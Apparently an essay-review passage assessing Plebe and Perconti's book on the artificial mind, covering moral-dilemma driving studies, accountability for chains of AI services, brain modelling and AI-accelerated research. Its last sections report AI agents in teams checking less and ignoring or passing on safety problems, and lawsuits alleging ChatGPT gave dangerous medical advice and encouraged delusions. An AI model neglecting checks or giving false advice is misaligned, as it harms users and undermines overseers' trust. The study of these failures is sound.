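The other paper, *Moral dilemmas in self-driving cars* (2020), is by Lucifora, Grasso and colleagues, including Perconti and Plebe. It reports an experiment in which 84 students from Messina, 74 of them women, drove in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a real driving seat. As they drove, a child suddenly ran into the road. They could hit the child, swerve right and kill three pedestrians, or swerve left and kill two road workers. Later they faced nearly the same situation in another part of the virtual city,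 but this time the simulation stopped and they had as long as they liked to choose.

| Choice | While driving | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the child | 92% | 35% |
| Kill two workers | not given separately | 61% |
| Kill three pedestrians | not given separately | 4% |

At least 57 per cent of the students must have changed their minds. After reflection, the most common reason was the value of the family, since many assumed that the child and the three pedestrians were a family. Lucifora and colleagues interpret the quick choices as mainly utilitarian, meaning that the students minimised the number of deaths. This design makes that hard to establish, because going straight on killed the fewest people but was also the default and the safest course for the driver. They acknowledge the point about the driver's safety, and that the sample is too small for definite conclusions. Every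 student made the quick choice first, so having already hit a child once may explain some of the difference between the quick and reflective choices.

Lucifora and colleagues agree that emotions are fundamental to human morality, but they see no need for a car to have artificial ones. They want the car to decide as people would in the same critical situation, however engineers achieve it. This is a sensible way to keep consciousness out of the design of a car. But their own results make the standard difficult to apply, because the students chose differently under pressure than when they had time to think. A car doesn't panic, and it is not obvious why it should copy the choices of people who had only a fraction of a second. Someone has to decide which human choices the car should follow, and the paper doesn't address that person's responsibility. They name liability for accidents as one of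 the two central ethical problems of self-driving cars, but deal only with the other, unavoidable harm.

### From one superintelligence to many abilities

No heading in the book's table of contents mentions the singularity. Plebe and Perconti had revised their view of it in a 2020 chapter on the "plurality" of intelligence, which revisits their earlier scepticism in the light of deep learning. The chapter cites several papers from 2017 and 2018 on neural networks that write short programs, although in 2012 Plebe and Perconti had seen no sign of this skill in any machine.

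Plebe and Perconti use "plurality" to mean that intelligence consists of many separate abilities which can combine, and that it is spreading through society in smart devices and the internet. The combinations may have properties that none of the parts has. For instance, a speech recogniser, a translation program and a voice synthesiser together make an interpreter. Ten abilities can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Most of these will be useless, but engineers need only a few good ones.

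This reverses the role of multiplicity in the 2012 equations, where every new process added to the work left to do. In the 2020 chapter, having many abilities makes a new sort of singularity possible. Plebe and Perconti doubt that it would produce the usual superintelligence and think it could instead lead to a "broken intelligence" that nobody owns or uses.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also reject the picture of a single mind that improves itself to godlike powers, but they still predict an explosion. They expect it to be plural, social and closely entangled with human beings, as they think earlier evolutionary transitions were. They have a point, because if a thousand programs jointly design better programs, the feedback that Yudkowsky described can run through the whole group. Spreading intelligence across a group therefore does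 not settle how fast it will grow.

### An answer that nobody gave

The bearer problem, the separation of a thought's content from anyone who produces or holds it, could undermine such an intelligence. Philosophers usually analyse a belief as an attitude that someone takes towards a content. When Anna believes that the bridge is closed, Anna is the bearer, believing is her attitude, and "the bridge is closed" is the content.

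Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a pharmacy's app, in Portuguese, whether she can also take ibuprofen. One automated service translates her question into English. Another searches medicine leaflets and returns a passage about how long adults in general may take ibuprofen. A third shortens the passage to a direct reply, and a fourth translates the reply into Portuguese. She reads that ibuprofen is safe for her for three days, although taking it with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding.

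The reply has a definite meaning and is false, but nobody believed it when it was produced. The author of the leaflet was writing about other patients and warned about blood thinners on another page. The programmers never considered the question, and no pharmacist saw the reply. The woman may be the first person to believe it, because she assumes that somebody competent already did.

Pocket calculators already produce content without a believer. A calculator shows that 1,234 × 5,678 is 7,006,652, and quite possibly nobody had ever believed that before. This worries no one, because calculators are reliable and anyone can check the result. But the app's user can do neither the search nor the check, so she has to trust a source that turns out not to exist.

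In chapter 1, Plebe and Perconti predict that the mind will spread through the social environment and no longer belong to a subject. That cannot quite be right, because they define a mind as including a first-person point of view. In the example, capacities such as translating and summarising spread without the experience that would make them a mind. The prediction is more convincing when they apply it to intelligence. They make it tentatively, recalling that boys once dreamed of X-ray glasses and hospitals got brain scanners instead. They also say it is too early to tell whether a world with intelligence everywhere and no one in charge would be better than the present one.

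In the publisher's summary, Plebe and Perconti go further and suggest that we may be heading for "an intelligence without accountability". This doesn't follow from the bearer problem. The law often holds companies responsible for things that none of their employees believed or intended, such as a brake that fails because of a defect nobody noticed. The pharmacy chose to offer the app and profits from it, so a court could treat the reply as the pharmacy's own, as it would a misprinted label. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia did something similar when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

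The forecast is more convincing where several companies share the work. Suppose that each of the four services handles 97 per cent of requests correctly, as its contract requires, and that errors are independent and never cancel out. The whole chain is then right in 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent, of cases, so roughly one reply in nine is wrong even though every supplier has met its contract. The pharmacy deals with the patient, so the law can still make it pay. If the patient had used a free program from an unknown source, they might have nobody to sue.

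Accountability also includes being able to give reasons. A pharmacist who gives bad advice can explain what she was thinking, and others can correct her. The pharmacy can pay compensation for the app's reply, but no one there can explain why they judged ibuprofen safe, because no one made that judgment. Plebe and Perconti have identified a real loss here. Records of what each service received and returned would make up for some of it, since an investigator could find where the blood thinner was dropped from the question. It is up to legislators and courts to decide whether companies must keep such records and who pays when they don't.

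## The book's reception, and its claims tested by events up to December 2026

The book has attracted very little published comment, and no scholarly review seems to have appeared in English or Italian. Perconti's CV from May 2026 lists none, though it records reviews of seven of his eight earlier books in journals and newspapers, most of them Italian, including five reviews of *E-mail filosofiche* (2006). The latest review in the CV dates from 2018, so he may have stopped keeping track. The bookseller Bookbot shows a single reader's rating of *The Future of the Artificial Mind*, 4.0 or "very good", with no written comment.

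Citations are scarce too. The University of Messina's record of Plebe and Perconti's book shows no citation data, which doesn't mean the book has no citations. Plebe himself cites it in passing in a 2025 paper, when describing how deep learning revived enthusiasm for AI. Bad timing may partly explain the lack of attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months after the book came out, and anyone looking for an introduction to AI in 2023 would have expected it to cover chatbots.

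The 2012 chapter on the slowdown thesis drew more of a response, since Yudkowsky replied to it in the same volume. His reply came a decade before the book, so it isn't evidence of the book's reception. Perconti's work on consciousness has also drawn more of a response. A journal published his 2026 article "Rethinking subjectivity" with commentaries by six other scholars.

### What Plebe and Perconti did next

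Perconti and Plebe's second book on AI, *Turing's Vision* (2025), is shorter and gives more room to language. It has separate chapters on language models, machine understanding, accountability and artificial consciousness. According to its publisher's description, it treats intelligence both as a way in which matter is organised and as something people naturally attribute to certain things. People can attribute intelligence to something that lacks the organisation for it. In the 1960s, some users felt that the program ELIZA understood them, although its organisation was very simple and it imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to prepared replies.

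Their recent papers deal with the narrower problem of what scientists can learn about the mind from neural language models that nobody fully understands. Researchers who simulate a mind or an animal usually begin with a hypothesis about how it works, build a machine that works that way and compare the two. *Co-Simulations of Brain Language Processing using Neural Language Models* (Angius, Perconti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot lobster from 2000. Its builders guessed that a lobster finds food because the chemical receptor on each antenna drives the legs on the opposite side, which turns the animal towards the stronger scent. The robot, which had wheels instead of legs, found the source from 60 centimetres away but not from 100. Changing the robot's starting direction and the distance between its receptors made no difference, so its builders concluded that the trail was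 too scattered farther from the source to show a direction.

Neural language models don't allow this kind of investigation, because nobody designed them to test a theory of the brain and their inner workings are about as obscure as the brain's. Angius and colleagues argue that researchers therefore end up using each system to study the other, which they call co-simulation. Their main example is an experiment by Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues (2023) that used brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. The researchers ran the same stories through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that activity in its layers partly predicted activity in the listeners' language areas. The predictions improved by 23 per cent on average when the researchers added information about upcoming words. The improvement peaked at eight words ahead, and frontal areas seemed to predict further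 ahead than temporal ones.

Angius and colleagues overstate the comparison of brain areas when they describe it as using the cortex as a model of the network. The researchers supplied the future words, so the improvement suggests that brains look further ahead, but it is little evidence about whether GPT-2 does. The calculation also still used the network to predict brain activity, whereas a real reversal would use brain scans to predict what happens inside the network. Co-simulation is a reasonable proposal, but this experiment carried out only one of its two directions.

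The experiment also counts against the 2012 premise that engineers need a theory of the brain's circuits, because GPT-2 predicted brain activity even though its engineers used no such theory.

### Psychology for machines

Plebe's paper with Alessandro Acciai, *Getting Even with Cognitive Science*, appeared in *Artificial minds, realism and evidence in science*, a 2025 conference volume edited by Ternullo and Antonelli. For decades, cognitive scientists used AI programs as stand-ins for the human mind. Acciai and Plebe argue that psychologists can now help AI research in return by testing neural language models with methods they developed for people, and that they may also learn something about people.

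Acciai and Plebe survey many such studies. One group gave several models a questionnaire on manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits, and all of them scored above the human average. Michal Kosinski gave eleven models two tests of whether a child can attribute a false belief to someone, with 20 new versions of each. One of the tests is similar to the story of Sally and her marble. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as a six-year-old. Acciai and Plebe think results like this make it increasingly hard to maintain that the models understand nothing.

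Acciai and Plebe admit that the method carries a serious risk of anthropomorphism, because the models converse so well. Their examples are people who talked to one at length. Robert Leib, a philosophy professor at Elon University, enrolled GPT-3 as a student under the name Kermit and published more than 500 pages of their conversations. GPT-3 generated a new word for what they were doing, "exoanthropology", with a definition falsely attributed to Wikipedia. Blake Lemoine, who tested the LaMDA model at Google, came to feel that he was talking to a conscious being, and Google fired him. Acciai and Plebe still think that avoiding human comparisons altogether would be the greater mistake. They point out that researchers studying animal behaviour avoided such comparisons for much of the twentieth century and later reconsidered.

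The comparison with animals is helpful up to a point, but language models are trained on millions of descriptions of human behaviour, and animals are not. A model's training text may have included a psychological test, or many discussions of it, so Kosinski wrote new versions. Tomer Ullman (2023) then made small changes to such tests, for example by making a container transparent so that anyone could see what was in it, and an earlier model, GPT-3.5, often gave wrong answers. Newer models may well cope with these changes, but passing one test shows little until researchers have varied it.

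Another problem with questionnaires, which Acciai and Plebe also mention, is that nobody has checked whether they measure what they should in language models. Psychologists spend years doing this for tests used on people. A person who agrees that manipulating others is worthwhile is somewhat more likely to do it, but it was not known whether GPT-3's answers predicted anything about its conduct. Watching how the model behaved would have been better.

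### Language, vision and the brain after 2012

Language has turned out to be the weakest of the three cases behind Plebe and Perconti's slowdown thesis. In 2012 they thought nothing had matched Elman's small network in twenty years. By 2024 Angius and colleagues were listing that network among the first attempts in the line of work that led to the Transformer, the design behind today's neural language models.

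Elman's network received words one at a time and had to store all its information about earlier words in one set of inner units. The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different words directly. For each word, the network calculates how relevant the other words are, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the lists of numbers that represent the words in those proportions. In "the bridge is closed because it is unsafe", the mixture for "it" might be 0.7 from "bridge" and 0.3 from everything else. Training determines how the network calculates relevance, so no programmer has to write a rule about pronouns.

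Vaswani and colleagues wanted better machine translation. Acciai, Perconti and Plebe (2024) observe that the resulting models have abilities far beyond translation, without specific training for them. Plebe and Perconti had found this generality lacking in Deep Blue and Watson.

The abilities now include mathematical research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version that a computer can check, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture is about problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximations. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more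 is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can do it unless efficient methods exist for a huge class of problems that most experts consider intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

The singularity hypothesis only requires machines to be good at research. They don't have to simulate a human mind, which a defender of the slowdown thesis could fairly say is different from proving theorems.

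The results for vision are similar. Besides the networks that predict activity beyond V1, Angius and colleagues cite one that reproduced features of the temporal cortex's system of face-recognising areas. Such networks still fail to explain many psychological findings about human vision, so on this subject Plebe and Perconti were closer to the truth about explanation than about performance.

Their third case, the modelling of nerve cells, holds up best. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons, based on a map of the connections between them. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons help to start feeding. But each simulated neuron only adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires at a threshold, a much simpler scheme than Hodgkin and Huxley's equations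 of 1952. The model also leaves out hormones and the growth of new connections. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a more detailed simulation of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and simulating them would still require a reliable map of their connections.

Detailed brain modelling has indeed been slow, but AI has advanced quickly without it. In 2012 Plebe and Perconti expected slow progress in brain modelling to hold AI back. Their observation that success reveals new things to explain looks sound, since nobody can yet fully explain how the Transformer uses language so well, but they seem to have been wrong to expect these new questions to slow AI down.

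### Does AI now speed up AI research?

In 2012 Plebe and Perconti wrote that no machine had shown even early skill at designing algorithms. This is no longer true. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number deserves some caution, but a rise this steep is unlikely to be only measurement error.

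The speed of progress does not rise in proportion to the share of the work that AI leads. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the time, and research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At a share of 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when few human steps remain. The calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks, but Claude can also try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for. However, it does not work instantly, and supervising it takes time.

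Google DeepMind's experience is harder to interpret. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The index is better evidence than a remark in an interview. But both claims could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI is compensating, so that progress looks steady but would have slowed without it.

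Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives reasons to expect something like this. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow step, such as manufacturing chips or waiting for an experiment to finish, can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance at chess. Plebe and Perconti's argument resembles the point about researchers, but they attribute the difficulty to the new questions each discovery raises, whereas Thorstad draws on measurements from several industries.

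*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one that needs less growth and would be nearly as worrying for safety. It also defends the strong version, with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth can occur. The weaker version is easier to defend in 2026. Thorstad's chip figure shows how much more research each improvement requires, but it comes from a period when every researcher was human and took decades to raise and educate. If AI systems can do the research, a company can add researchers by buying chips. Growth then depends on how much money, electricity and chip supply is available, and on whether the remaining human steps become the bottleneck.

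On this evidence, the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described in 2012 has begun, at least at Anthropic. Nobody has shown that each round raises the growth rate further, which an intelligence explosion requires.

### Teams of agents and a company in court

In the publisher's summary, Plebe and Perconti forecast an intelligence without accountability. At the time, few people used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Companies now run these agents in teams, so researchers can check whether anyone is still responsible for what the agents do.

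In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan et al. studied why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent. Using software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

The term comes from research on people. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. It is uncertain whether agents behave this way for similar reasons. They may have learned it from human writing, or lack instructions about who should check.

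The remedies suggest that instructions matter a lot. Appointing one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification reliably helped, but letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not. These results support Plebe and Perconti's worry about intelligence that nobody is in charge of, but they also make the problem look much easier to solve than the book's forecast does, because people who build a team of agents can decide who is in charge.

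A safety lead is responsible only in the sense that checking is its job. It cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so somebody else has to be accountable to the people the team harms. When the harm involves a chatbot, American authorities have tried to hold its developer accountable. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

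These are allegations, and the courts may reject them. But the suits count against the forecast in its broadest form, because the states named a defendant without having to settle whether ChatGPT believed what it wrote. The claim that OpenAI misled the public is about the company's own statements, so the bearer problem doesn't arise. The defendant was easy to identify here, however, because OpenAI built ChatGPT, sells it and advertises it under its own name. A patient misinformed by a chain of services from four companies would find it much harder to work out whom to sue.
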